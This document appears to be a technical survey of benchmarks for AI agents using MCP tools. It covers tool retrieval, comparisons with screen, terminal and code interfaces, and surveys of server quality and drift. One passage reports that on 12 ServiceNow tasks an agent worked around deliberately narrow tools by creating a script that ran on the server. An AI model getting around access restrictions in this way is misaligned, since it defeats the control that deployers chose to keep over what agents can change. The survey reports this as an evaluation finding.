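On average, Claude Opus 4.8 made 1.0% of its calls per task to canaries, compared with 17.8% for GPT-5.2 and 31.1% for GPT-4.1. Adding the chosen canaries lowered GPT-5.2's success rate by 11 percentage points but had no significant effect on Opus 4.8's.

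Calling a canary does less harm if the model then switches to a correct tool. Runs that switched succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 16% for the other runs that called a canary. A test that penalises every wrong call would treat both groups the same, even though trying a tool and switching may be a sensible way to learn about an unfamiliar server.

More canaries did not always lead to more mistakes. Five of the six hosted models sent a smaller share of their calls to canaries when all six types were present. Anand and Chattaraj suggest that the models read the descriptions more carefully when they had a larger number of similar tools to compare. But the success rate of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, fell 48 points compared with its runs without canaries.

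### Searching 527 tools

In LiveMCPBench, the model first has to find the right tools among 527 on 70 servers, whereas the canary models could see every tool. Mo and colleagues chose servers that need no access keys, which makes the test easier for others to repeat. The 95 tasks are everyday requests, such as summarising the day's news and saving the summary as a PDF. At each step, the model can search for tools or run one, and each search returns five.

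The retriever turns the query and the descriptions into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. It then measures how similar the query is to the description of each server ($s_{\text{server}}$) and each tool ($s_{\text{tool}}$), and ranks the tools by

$$\text{score} = (s_{\text{server}} \times s_{\text{tool}}) \times \max(s_{\text{server}}, s_{\text{tool}})$$

Suppose one tool has a similarity of 0.7 and its server has a similarity of 0.6, which gives a score of 0.294. Another tool has a similarity of only 0.5, but its server has 0.8, so it scores 0.32 and ranks higher. A well-described tool can therefore be hard to find if its server's description is vague.

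Claude Sonnet 4 solved 78.95% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4 solved 70.53%, and GPT-5 solved 52.63%. The other nine models scored between 30% and 49%. An LLM judge graded the runs and agreed with human graders about 80% of the time, so small differences in these scores mean little. A second judge ranked the top three models in the same order.

The better models tended to search more and use more tools. However, Claude Opus 4 solved fewer tasks than Claude Sonnet 4 even though it searched more, averaging 4.35 searches per task compared with 2.98.

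Mo and colleagues then changed the search settings for Claude Sonnet 4:

| Setting | Success rate | p-value compared with the main setting |
|---|---|---|
| Five results per search (main setting) | 78.95% | – |
| One result | 64.21% | 0.02 |
| Ten results | 78.95% | 1.00 |
| Five results, different embedding model | 76.84% | 0.84 |

Only the drop to one result was statistically significant. Mo and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is the retrieval method itself, not these settings. Another possible explanation is that five results nearly always include the right tool, so showing ten does not help and most of the remaining failures have another cause.

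Their stronger evidence comes from people who read the failed runs of the two Claude models and sorted the causes into four groups:

- **Query errors:** the model asks for the wrong thing, such as a single tool that both finds news and makes a PDF.
- **Retrieval errors:** the query is good, but the retriever misses a suitable tool.
- **Tool errors:** the model finds the right tool but calls it incorrectly, for example with a parameter called `path name` instead of `path`.
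- **Other errors:** something else goes wrong, such as a network timeout.

Nearly half of the failures were retrieval errors. In one, the model searched for a tool to convert a YouTube video to MP3, but the retriever missed a suitable download tool because its description used the phrase "extract audio tracks". A better retriever might have matched the two phrases by meaning, but adding "MP3" to the description or trying a second query with different words might also have worked. Because any of these changes could have prevented the failure, reading the failed run isn't enough to tell whether the retriever, the description or the query was at fault.

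### Separating the retriever, the description and the model

The best way to find the cause is to change one part and run the task again. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues did this with 175 tasks in a simulated software company. In one condition, the model got a small set of tools that annotators had found sufficient for the task. In the other, it had to search all 18,505 tools. They also measured recall, the share of the annotated tools that the model's searches returned.

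| Model | Tools provided | Tools found by search | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 48.0% | 39.4% | 69.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47.4% | 39.4% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5 | 44.6% | 42.3% | 58.7% |
| o3 | 40.6% | 37.1% | 53.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.9% | 22.9% | 32.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.0% | 27.4% | 44.9% |

GPT-5 completed only four fewer tasks when it had to search for tools, while GPT-5-mini completed 28 fewer. Both used the same retriever and the same descriptions, so the difference must come from how the models wrote queries and used the results. GPT-5 often inferred from a tool's parameters that it needed another tool. For example, after finding the tool for sending a message, it searched for a way to look up the username that the tool required. GPT-4.1 often searched for such a tool only after getting an error.

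Recall alone poorly predicts task success. Claude Opus 4.1 found more of the annotated tools than GPT-5, but its success rate fell more when it had to search for tools instead of receiving them. GPT-5 found only 58.7% of the annotated tools and did almost as well as when it received them all. The annotated tools are one sufficient set, and other tools can often do the same job.

Switching to a retriever with a stronger embedding model improved GPT-4.1's results but made no meaningful difference to GPT-5-mini's. GPT-5-mini probably needs to write better queries before it can benefit from a better retriever. Queries matter a great deal in this test. When Esfandiarpoor and colleagues used the task description itself as the query, the top 20 results included only 16.2% of the annotated tools.

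Esfandiarpoor and colleagues also examined tasks that GPT-4.1 had solved when given the tools but failed when it had to search for them. In half of these tasks, it found the right tools but didn't follow the instructions. For example, it deleted only some of the code repositories when the user had asked it to delete them all. In another third, it settled for a tool that only looked relevant, such as one that posts in a channel when the task called for a private message. They suspect that the longer context from searching makes a model follow instructions less well.

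Chance may explain some of these failures. A model that solves a task half the time in both conditions has a 25% chance of succeeding with the tools provided and then failing with search. To rule this out, evaluators need to run each condition several times.

With enough runs, an evaluator can divide the cost of searching into two parts. Suppose search returns all the needed tools in 80 of 100 tasks. On those 80, the model solves 44 with the tools provided and 40 with search. On the other 20, it solves 8 with the tools provided and 2 with search. The total loss is

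$$(44 - 40) + (8 - 2) = 10 \text{ tasks}$$

The model fails six tasks where the search misses a needed tool and four where the search finds every needed tool. A retriever that never missed a tool would probably fix most of the first six failures but not the other four.

Different changes isolate different parts of the system:

| Change | Keep the same | A better score points to |
|---|---|---|
| Provide the needed tools instead of requiring search | Model, tasks | The whole search step |
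| Use a different retriever | Model, descriptions | The retriever |
| Let a stronger model write the queries | Retriever, descriptions, the model that does the task | The queries |
| Rewrite the descriptions | Retriever, model, what the tools do | The descriptions |
| Add any missing tools to the search results | Model, amount of text returned | Missed tools, not the burden of searching |

Esfandiarpoor and colleagues made the first two changes. Anand and Chattaraj rewrote descriptions, but their models did not have to search for tools, so their results do not show how wording affects a retriever. This gap is important because the quality of descriptions varies widely across real servers.

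Better search would still leave some tasks unsolved. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues also tested models on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform, which supplies nearly 17,000 of the tools. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 each completed nine of ten simple tasks, such as deleting a particular resource, so they could find and call individual Azure tools. But each completed only one of seven complex tasks, such as repairing a broken application. The models often assumed a common cause without checking it, or gave up when one region had no capacity instead of trying another.

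## Experiments comparing MCP with other interfaces

Some experiments vary how a model acts on a service. Instead of calling MCP tools, an agent can click through an application's windows, type commands in a terminal or write a program. If the same model does much better with one interface than another, its MCP score partly reflects the interface. A fair comparison must give the model the same capabilities, equally good instructions and an equal budget with each interface.

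### With tools and without them

The simplest experiments compare models with and without MCP tools. *Help or Hurdle?* (Song, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) does this with MCPGAUGE, a test that covers six commercial models and 30 sets of MCP tools, such as web search and Wikipedia.

They first wrote 160 requests that need outside information, such as today's weather. Each request has two versions, one that doesn't mention tools and one that tells the model to use them. The table shows how often the models made a suitable tool call in their first reply and in a two-turn conversation.

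| Model | Not told, one turn | Not told, two turns | Told, one turn | Told, two turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53% | 86% | 56% | 88% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 53% | 89% | 6% | 88% |
| Mistral-3 | 50% | 75% | 62% | 79% |
| Claude-4 | 38% | 86% | 54% | 86% |
| GPT-4 | 10% | 34% | 11% | 36% |

Song and colleagues conclude that most models need a "warm-up" before they use tools. But the second message also gives the model another chance and can add instructions, and either could explain the increase. Qwen-2.5 dropped from 53% to 6% when told to use tools, a result odd enough that the prompt's wording may have caused it.

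They then tested the models on 25 existing sets of exam questions, text-completion items and programming problems. Scores were on average 9.5% lower with MCP than without it. The reported declines were 1.4% for knowledge, 10.2% for reasoning and 17.0% for programming, although the individual programming scores imply a decline of about 14%. Results varied widely. Qwen-2.5 fell from 79% to 38% on one programming set, while GPT-4 rose from 39% to 65% on a set of maths problems. MCP also multiplied the number of input tokens by between 3.25 and 236.5.

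Most of these questions can be answered without looking anything up, but the prompts told the models to use tools. Song and colleagues also analysed only the runs in which a model made an MCP call. If models call tools more often on hard questions, this selection could lower the score with MCP even if the tools did no harm. The results suggest that pushing a 2025 model to search when it doesn't need to can make its answers worse. They provide little evidence about work that requires tools, and none of the 2026 experiments below repeats the test on newer models.

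### Operating a screen

*MCPWorld* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared MCP with graphical interfaces that can do the same work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 201 tasks in ten desktop applications, including the code editor VS Code and the 3D program Blender. The model used screenshots, mouse and keyboard in one condition, only MCP tools in another, and both in a third.

| Steps a person needs | Tasks | Screen | MCP | Both |
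|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | 73 | 90.41% | 63.01% | 90.41% |
| 5 to 10 | 83 | 72.29% | 51.81% | 74.70% |
| More than 10 | 45 | 35.56% | 40.00% | 51.11% |
| All | 201 | 70.65% | 53.23% | 75.12% |

The interfaces did not give the agents the same capabilities. Nearly half of the failures with MCP alone happened because the application's server lacked a function the task needed. Without those tasks, the MCP agent's success rate was about 69%, close to the screen agent's rate on the full set. The screen agent could also run terminal commands, which the MCP agent could not.

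The MCP agent did relatively better on long tasks, where each extra click gives the screen agent another chance to make a mistake. But on the hardest tasks, it completed only two more out of 45 than the screen agent. Each run had a 300-second limit, which caused 19% of the screen agent's failures and none of the MCP agent's, so a longer limit might have favoured the screen agent.

*OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) added 158 MCP tools to the desktop benchmark OSWorld. It tested models on 361 tasks with screen control alone and with both screen control and the tools. It did not test the MCP tools alone.

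| Model | Screen, 15 steps | Screen and tools, 15 steps | Screen, 50 steps | Screen and tools, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30.2% | 35.3% | 40.1% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.4% | 20.5% | 13.3% | 27.2% |
| OpenAI o3 | 8.3% | 20.4% | 12.8% | 25.2% |

A limit on steps favours tools, because a single tool call can install an editor extension, which takes at least four actions on the screen. The limit does not explain all of the gain from tools, since o3 solved more tasks with tools and 15 steps than with the screen alone and 50 steps. Claude 4 Sonnet, however, solved more with the screen alone and 50 steps.

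The tools in OSWorld-MCP also suited its tasks unusually well. Jia and colleagues had o3 write programs to solve those tasks and turned 72 working programs into tools. They added tools from existing servers, and reviewers removed any that were useful for only one task. Even so, this collection probably fits the tasks better than one whose makers had never seen them. MCPWorld, by contrast, shows what happens when tools are missing.

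Jia and colleagues also conclude that models use tools too rarely, because the highest "tool invocation rate", Claude 4 Sonnet's, was only 36.3%. But this measure counts only tasks that the model solved, so Claude 4 Sonnet's rate could not exceed its success rate of 43.3%. In about 84% of the tasks it solved, its decision whether to use a tool matched human reviewers' judgment of whether one would help.

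### Narrow tools, general tools and the terminal

In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) come closer to separating the protocol from the tools. They work at the business software company ServiceNow and tested agents on 729 tasks in its product, in the code-hosting service GitLab and in the business system ERPNext. One agent used popular open-source MCP servers, another used a browser, and a third typed commands in a terminal. The researchers also identified 444 tasks of a kind that all three agents should be able to do.

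| Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6, all tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, all tasks | Sonnet 4.6, 444 tasks | Opus 4.6, 444 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product's MCP server | 32.9% | 39.2% | 51.6% | 60.0% |
| Browser | 72.2% | 79.9% | 69.6% | 78.7% |
| Terminal | 72.7% | 78.7% | 72.7% | 78.8% |
| One general API tool | 73.5% | 79.2% | – | – |

Missing tools account for much of the gap between MCP and the terminal. The ServiceNow server has 83 tools, but none for ordering from the product catalogue or reading a dashboard chart, and 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks require something the server cannot do. On the 444 tasks that the MCP tools can complete, Sonnet 4.6's gap shrinks from 40 percentage points to 21. Some of the remaining gap comes from tools that are too narrow. For example, a tool for creating an incident report may accept a handful of fields when the underlying service accepts dozens.

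Bechard and colleagues then replaced the product's tools with one called `api_call`, which sends any request to the service. The agent had no terminal and could not save files, but it did as well as the terminal agent and cost less. With Sonnet 4.6, the cost per task was $0.15, compared with $0.56 for the terminal and $3.29 for the browser. An MCP server could offer a general tool like this. The browser agent already worked through MCP, using the Playwright server's 21 tools for controlling a browser. So, as Bechard and colleagues point out, the low scores in the first row reflect the particular tools rather than the protocol.

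However, a general tool gives a company less control over what an agent can change, so the company may choose narrow tools instead. Narrow tools do not always restrict the agent as intended. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, the agent worked around missing tools by creating a script that ran on the server.

### When both routes can do the task

*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) compares MCP with the command line on a task that an agent can complete with either. The agent has to find an issue on GitHub, create a branch, apply a patch, commit it, open a pull request and count the files in a directory. It had either GitHub's official MCP server, with 44 tools, or a terminal with GitHub's command-line program, `gh`. The experiment ran five models in seven scaffolds, five of which support MCP.

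Within those five scaffolds, 16 of 19 runs succeeded by each route. When the configurations that used locally hosted models were repeated, 25 of 29 runs succeeded by each route. This is good evidence against a large difference between the routes on this task, but not enough to rule out a moderate one.

In the 13 comparable pairs of successful runs, which shared a model and scaffold, the MCP run used between 0.43 and 29 times as many input tokens as the command-line run, with a median of 0.93. Repeated runs of the same configuration typically varied by a factor of 1.5, so most of these differences could be due to chance. The scaffold mattered more. With only the command line, the median successful run used 14,660 input tokens in a minimal scaffold called pi and 410,797 in Claude Code, although the two scaffolds ran different mixes of models.

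Before their main experiment, Alier Forment and colleagues ran a trial that connected the GitHub server in 21 runs. The agents could also reach GitHub in other ways, and only six runs used the MCP tools exclusively. Naming the interface in the prompt and telling the agent to use it made little difference. For the MCP condition of the main experiment, they removed the login details that the terminal would have needed. If a terminal is available during an MCP test, the result may partly measure how well the agent uses the terminal, so evaluators should check the recorded calls.

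### The same actions in two formats

A terminal lets an agent combine programs in ways that a list of tools does not. Shi, Pang and Li (2026), in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, removed this advantage. They defined one set of actions and presented it to the model either as MCP-style tools with typed arguments or as text commands. For the meeting-room server, the second format might look like this:

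```
find-rooms --date 2026-12-14 --hour 10 --seats 8
```

The harness translates either format into the same action and runs it with the same code. There is no real terminal behind the commands, so any difference must come from how the model sees the actions, writes them and receives feedback. The tasks take place in three simulated environments, for household chores, online shopping and school science. These are the scores for four of the six models:

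| Model | Chores, MCP | Chores, commands | Shopping, MCP | Shopping, commands | Science, MCP | Science, commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 95.5 | 99.3 | 83.5 | 83.0 | 75.3 | 77.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 78.4 | 73.9 | 65.7 | 61.6 | 60.7 | 61.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.2 | 56.7 | 83.3 | 84.5 | 54.0 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.1 | 56.7 | 64.4 | 59.5 | 35.1 | 39.5 |

Neither format is better overall. Across all six models and three environments, models scored higher with commands in ten cases and with MCP in eight, with a median gap of about four points. Many of these gaps could be due to chance, but Qwen3-14B's 37-point gap on the chores is too large to be. Qwen3-14B and Gemini 2.5 Flash appear equally good at the chores when tested with commands, but Gemini scores 47 points higher with MCP.

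Shi and colleagues also investigated whether models chose the wrong action or formatted the right one incorrectly. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash choose an action first and then write it in the required format. If the format was invalid, the model could correct it but not change the action. Its score on the chores rose by 9.0 points with MCP and 1.5 points with commands. Some of the original failures were therefore probably formatting mistakes, although choosing the action in a separate step may also have helped.

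### Writing code that calls the tools

An agent can also keep the MCP tools but call them from a program, as in the programmatic tool calling that Zeng and colleagues tried. The harness turns each tool into a function that the model's script can use. Anthropic described this approach in a post called *Code execution with MCP*, and the internet company Cloudflare has a similar system. Alier Forment and colleagues describe Anthropic's account as an engineering report rather than a controlled comparison. In the meeting-room example, a script could make the whole booking:

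```python
rooms = find_rooms(date="2026-12-14", hour=10, seats=8)
cheapest = min(rooms, key=lambda room: room["price"])
hold = hold_room(room=cheapest["name"])
confirm_booking(hold_id=hold["hold_id"])
```

This script fails on the second line because the server returns a line of text ("Free: Elm (8 seats, 40 euros)..."), not a list of rooms with prices. A model that calls tools one at a time would read the text and continue, but a model that writes the script in advance has to know what each tool returns, and the tool schemas in the earlier example describe only the inputs.

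In *Beyond Plain MCP*, Rai (2026) ran three open models on 119 tasks with 42 tools on simulated servers. In one version of the code condition, handwritten hints described what each tool returns.

| Model | Tools called one by one | Code with hints | Code without hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 66.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 16.0% |

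With hints, code did at least as well as ordinary tool calls for all three models and used 70% to 90% fewer tokens. Without hints, code did much worse for Gemma and Nemotron, so a study that tested only with hints or only without them could have reached the opposite conclusion about those two models.

The two routes also differed in how the model found its tools, since it saw all 42 in the ordinary condition but searched for them in the code condition. In another comparison, a small model first picked a few tools for both routes. Code still had higher success rates, at 98.3% against 82.4% for Qwen, 93.3% against 86.6% for Gemma and 67.2% against 56.3% for Nemotron. But the 119 tasks come from only 21 templates. When Rai allowed for this, code's advantage on his combined measure of success, tokens and time was statistically significant only for Qwen.

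Other studies also find that code often works at least as well. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) compared code with ordinary tool calls on BFCL, and Rai reports that code matched or beat tool calls for 11 of the 14 models. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested several GPT models on ten MCP-Bench servers. The two approaches scored similarly on most tasks, but code needed far fewer turns.

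Code scored lower on some tasks that needed three servers, because the model left a condition out of its script. An agent that calls tools one at a time can notice such a problem when it sees an unexpected result. Felendler and colleagues also found that step-by-step calls sometimes worked better for open-ended reading, such as summarising Wikipedia pages, while code suited calculations and repeated operations.

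### How far an MCP result carries over

The studies differ in how closely they matched the routes:

| Study | Powers | Instructions | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Tools against no tools | Told to use tools only with MCP | Far more input with MCP |
| Yan and colleagues | MCP lacked functions | Same agent framework | 300 seconds each |
| Jia and colleagues | Tools added to the screen | Same agent framework | Same number of steps |
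| Bechard and colleagues | Unequal, then nearly equal with a general tool | Extra guidance for the browser | Costs measured, not matched |
| Alier Forment and colleagues | Both could do the task | Depended on the scaffold | Tokens measured, not matched |
| Shi and colleagues | Identical actions | Built from the same definitions | Same interaction budget |
| Rai | Same underlying tools | Handwritten hints for code | Same limit on turns |

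Equal limits on steps or turns do not make token use equal. In the test by Shi and colleagues, Qwen3-14B used about 297,000 tokens per household task with MCP and 242,000 with commands. It still scored lower with MCP, so a shortage of tokens is unlikely to explain that result. In the other studies, it is harder to tell how much a larger budget would have helped the lower-scoring interface.

A low MCP score is therefore weak evidence that a model will fail through another interface, unless the evaluator has checked that the tools could do everything the tasks required. Sonnet 4.6 more than doubled its success rate when it got a general API tool. A high score is better evidence of ability, but the model may not do as well when it has to write its own commands or use tools less suited to the tasks.

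An agent can have similar success rates with two interfaces but solve different tasks with each. On ServiceNow, Sonnet 4.6 solved 73.6% of tasks with the terminal and 72.4% with the browser, but it solved 55 tasks only with the terminal and 51 only with the browser. Some of these differences might disappear in a rerun, but others depend on the interface. The terminal agent failed every task that required an administrator to act as another user because it never worked out how to reproduce the browser's session cookies, while a browser agent could switch users in two clicks.

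## What surveys of real servers show about realism and drift

Most MCP benchmarks are somewhat realistic because they use tools built for ordinary work. But evaluators tend to choose servers that are well known and start without trouble. For example, MCP-AgentBench excluded most of its candidate servers, and Toolathlon uses repaired ones. Surveys of published servers show what these choices leave out.

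### A random draw from the registry

The official MCP registry is a public list where developers announce their servers. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, counted 24,135 servers there on 22 August 2026. Of these, 7,258 were active packages that users can install from npm, a large store of JavaScript software, and run locally. Afsar drew 400 of them at random and tried once to start each, without repairing any or supplying passwords or keys.

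| Outcome | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Started and answered | 195 | 48.8% |
| Failed to start or answer | 150 | 37.5% |
| Needed credentials | 53 | 13.3% |
| Package unavailable | 2 | 0.5% |

With only one attempt, a temporary fault counts as a failure, so the true share of working servers may be higher. The test also opened with the `initialize` handshake, which the July 2026 revision removed. A server that supports only that revision would fail, but few developers are likely to have dropped older versions within a month.

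Afsar had earlier run the same test on 24 well-known servers, and 16 (66.7%) worked. Afsar treats the gap of 17.9 percentage points between this result and the random draw's as the size of the selection effect. Choosing well-known servers probably does raise the share that work, but 24 servers are too few to measure by how much. A 95% confidence interval for 16 out of 24 runs from about 47% to 82%, which includes the result for the random draw.

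The working servers offered 2,766 tools, and none had a serious error in its tool schema. However, 58.8% of the tools had no safety annotations, compared with 41.5% in the well-known set. These optional labels show, for example, whether a tool only reads data or can destroy something, and a host can use them to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. In the random draw, 72 servers labelled all their tools and 122 labelled none. If the well-known servers also tended to label all their tools or none, their figure reflects the habits of at most 16 developers.

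An agent in a benchmark of selected servers therefore rarely has to deal with one that won't start. In ordinary use, it might have to notice the problem and tell the user or find another server. The missing labels affect a score only if the harness shows labels to the model or acts on them.

### Repeated tools in benchmark data

Afsar also compared the real tools with those in BFCL v4 and UltraTool, another benchmark with invented tools. Afsar joined each tool's name and description, removed exact copies, and measured how much the wording of the remaining tools overlapped using TF-IDF cosine similarity. This measure gives more weight to rare words and runs from 0 (no words in common) to 1. A tool counts as a near-duplicate if its similarity to another tool in the same collection is at least 0.70.

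| Collection | Distinct tools | Near-duplicates | Near-duplicates across servers or tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real servers | 2,756 | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| BFCL v4 | 2,724 | 16.7% | 16.4% |
| UltraTool | 2,032 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Near-duplicate tools on real servers come from families, such as the tools for listing, reading and creating the same kind of record. In BFCL, near-duplicates mostly come from different tasks, so the benchmark has less variety than its number of tasks suggests. UltraTool shows that invented tools don't have to be repetitive.

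The 0.0% for real servers is weaker evidence than it looks, because Afsar compared a small sample of servers with nearly complete sets of benchmark tools. Suppose one of the 7,258 servers has a single near-copy by another developer. If the draw includes that server, it has only a 5.5% chance of also including the copy:

$$\frac{399}{7257} \approx 5.5\%$$

The copy must also start. Afsar cites a study that found widespread copying of code among MCP servers, so the full registry probably contains more near-duplicates from different developers than the sample does. The measure also misses tools that do the same thing but are described in different words.

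### Published servers and used servers

An evaluator could reply that a random draw is the wrong standard, since it gives an abandoned experiment the same weight as a server with a million users. Let $x_i$ be 1 if server $i$ works and 0 if it does not, and let $u_i$ be its number of users. The share of published servers that work and the share weighted by use are

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\sum_i u_i x_i}{\sum_i u_i}$$

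Suppose three servers for booking meeting rooms have 9,900, 50 and 50 users, and only the first one works. Then 33% of the published servers work, but 99% of users have a working one.

Download counts are the best available data on use. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 servers for the UK AI Security Institute and found download counts for 3,854 of the servers. A language model sorted the tools by what they do.

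| Kind of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Action, such as editing a file or sending an email | 36.0% | 64.8% |
| Perception, such as searching or reading data | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning, such as calculating or planning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Any of these in an open-ended environment, such as a web browser | 14.3% | 45.4% |

Companies' official servers supply only about 5% of the tools but account for 45 million of the 78 million downloads. This supports choosing popular servers for a benchmark. But the data are also evidence against limiting agents to reading, as MCP-Atlas does, because nearly two thirds of downloads are for tools that change something.

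Downloads are an imperfect measure of use. A developer who sets up the same server on ten machines adds ten downloads, even if no agent ever calls it. The figures leave out remote servers and the connectors built into chat products. They also count each installation as equal use of every tool on the server. Stein warns that the figures may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. Programming and other IT servers made up 90% of these downloads but about 80% of uses on Smithery, a directory that also counts remote servers.

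Neither survey reports the share of servers that work, weighted by use, which is the number an evaluator would most want. Afsar started the servers but did not count their users, and Stein counted downloads without checking which servers would start.

### How well developers describe their tools

Popular servers can still have poor descriptions. In *I lint-scanned 36 popular MCP servers*, Li (2026) graded the servers with a program Li wrote for the purpose. Fifteen got an A, but 11 got a D or F, including the official servers of MongoDB and Notion. The most common fault was a parameter with a name and type but no explanation. An archived, unmaintained Slack server got one of the highest grades.

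Li also gave a model simple tasks to see whether the grades mattered. It always chose the right tool on well-described servers, but only 84% of the time on the lowest-graded one, Firecrawl. When none of Firecrawl's 26 tools suited a request, the model used one anyway half the time. With small, well-described sets of tools, it always declined such requests. The test was small and relied on one developer's rules, but larger studies also found widespread faults.

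*Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 856 tools on 103 servers and found at least one defect in 97.1% of the descriptions, with 56% not stating the tool's purpose clearly. *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 10,831 servers and found that about 32% explained some parameter wrongly and 29% did not describe what a tool returns. Missing return descriptions are a particular problem for agents that write code to call tools, as Rai's experiment showed.

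To see how much the defects matter, Hasan and colleagues rewrote the descriptions and reran tasks from MCP-Universe. The success rate rose by a median of 5.85 percentage points, but the number of steps rose by a median of 67%, and results got worse in about one in six combinations of model and subject. Leaving the examples out of the rewritten descriptions made no significant difference. When Wang and colleagues gave a model several servers that did the same job, it chose the one with a good description 72% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance.

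If an evaluator leaves poor tool descriptions unchanged, the score partly measures how well someone else wrote them. Rewriting them makes the test a better measure of the model but less like the servers people connect.

A clear description can also be false. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared the descriptions of 19,200 tools with their code and found a mismatch in 9.93%. They had a language model check each tool twice, once with a prompt that asked whether the description and code were consistent and once with a prompt that asked whether they were inconsistent. If the answers conflicted, they used a third prompt to decide.

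Most often, the description included something that the code did not do. Some tools also did things that their descriptions left out. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with the example of a weather tool that also saves the city in the user's history and reports the search to an analytics service. If an evaluator simulated this tool from its description, the simulation would lack these hidden effects.

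### Changes in listings, interfaces and availability

Surveys and benchmarks both become outdated as developers change their servers. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, compared 120 copies of the official registry over 89 days. On a typical day, about 1.47% of entries changed. If those changes fell on servers at random, the share that had changed after 30 days would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.01465)^{30} \approx 36\%$$

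The measured share was only 11.9%, because the same servers kept changing. Among servers that Bharti observed often enough, the most active 5% produced 61% of the changes, and three quarters never changed. The description changed within 30 days in only 3.3% of entries. It is a registry summary of up to 100 characters, separate from the tool descriptions that a model reads.

The tools themselves may change much more. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared early and later versions of servers and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and deprecated another 22.1%. The share of remote servers that worked also fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in 12 weeks. Padilla's *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security study of servers on the open internet, found an even faster decline. According to Afsar's summary, 41.6% of the confirmed servers disappeared within three days. Some of these may have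 been temporarily offline or short-lived experiments, so an evaluator using established servers would probably lose fewer.

### How DynamicMCPBench builds and scores tasks

A tool can also keep its name, parameters and description but return different results. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *DynamicMCPBench*, measured this kind of drift with recordings that they had made for a benchmark on 121 live servers. They built and scored the tasks as follows:

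1. A language model reads the tools on one or more servers and writes a realistic goal.
2. An agent pursues the goal on the live servers, and the harness records the run.
3. If the run succeeds, another model turns it into a task. It writes a request that names no tools and a list of checkpoints, the effects that any solution should produce.
4. A script checks the recorded run against the list and discards the task if a required effect is missing.
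5. The tested model attempts the task three times, receiving the recorded responses instead of live ones, and the score is pass^3.

A checkpoint can require a successful call to one of several equivalent tools, or a certain value in the results. A task can also require some effects to come before others and forbid certain actions.

In one task, the user wants to compare the finances and recent performance of Apple, Microsoft and Google. The recorded run used the `download` tool to get a year of share prices, but a model may also use `get_price_history`. Kamiński and colleagues say they never grade the final answer, but one checkpoint in this task requires the final message to contain words such as "Apple" and "balance sheet".

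The scoring is strict because only 15.5% of the tool checkpoints accept more than one tool. As with Cloud-OpsBench, a model can also fail by making a sensible call that isn't in the recording.

Kamiński and colleagues tested 24 models on 750 tasks. The best, Qwen3.7-Max, solved 51.2%, and 31% of the tasks were not solved by any model. The average success rate was 39% on tasks that needed one or two tools in sequence and 13% on those that needed five or more.

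These scores probably understate what the models can do. In 975 human reviews of one model's results, the reviewers agreed with 95% of the passes but thought that half of the failures (230 of 461) should have passed. They judged that the model succeeded in 74% of the reviewed cases, while the script passed only 53%. When Kamiński and colleagues applied the check in step 4 to the finished benchmark, it also flagged 104 of the 750 tasks. Removing those raised every model's score by about six points.

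In the main test, the model always receives the tools it needs plus eight distractors. Kamiński and colleagues compared this prepared set with two alternatives on a subset of 150 tasks. MiniMax-M3 solved 44% with the prepared set, 36% when it saw all 1,168 tools, and 24% when a search component chose eight tools for it. The search returned every needed tool for only 48% of the tasks, so missing tools were a bigger problem for this model than a long list.

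### Running the recorded calls again

To measure drift, Kamiński and colleagues replayed the calls from 246 of their recorded trajectories against the live servers. No language model took part, so any difference had to come from the servers, the services behind them or the test set-up. They left out servers that can change data.

| Category | Meaning | Share of 938 completed calls |
|---|---|---|
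| Identical | The result matches the recording | 33% |
| Drifted | The call works but returns something different | 67% |
| Broken | The call fails because the interface changed or stored data vanished | 0.4% |
| Unresolved | The call fails for an unknown reason | Not included (320 further calls) |

The broken share amounts to about four calls. If all the unresolved calls were permanently broken too, the share would be

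$$\frac{4 + 320}{938 + 320} \approx 26\%$$

Even then, changed results would be more common than broken calls. A harness that checks only for errors would miss most of this drift.

The rate of identical results depends heavily on the subject. Tools for software developers returned them in 90% of calls, compared with 19% for science and health tools, although both figures come from fewer than 50 calls. Legal servers account for 46% of all calls. Without them, the rate would be about 38%.

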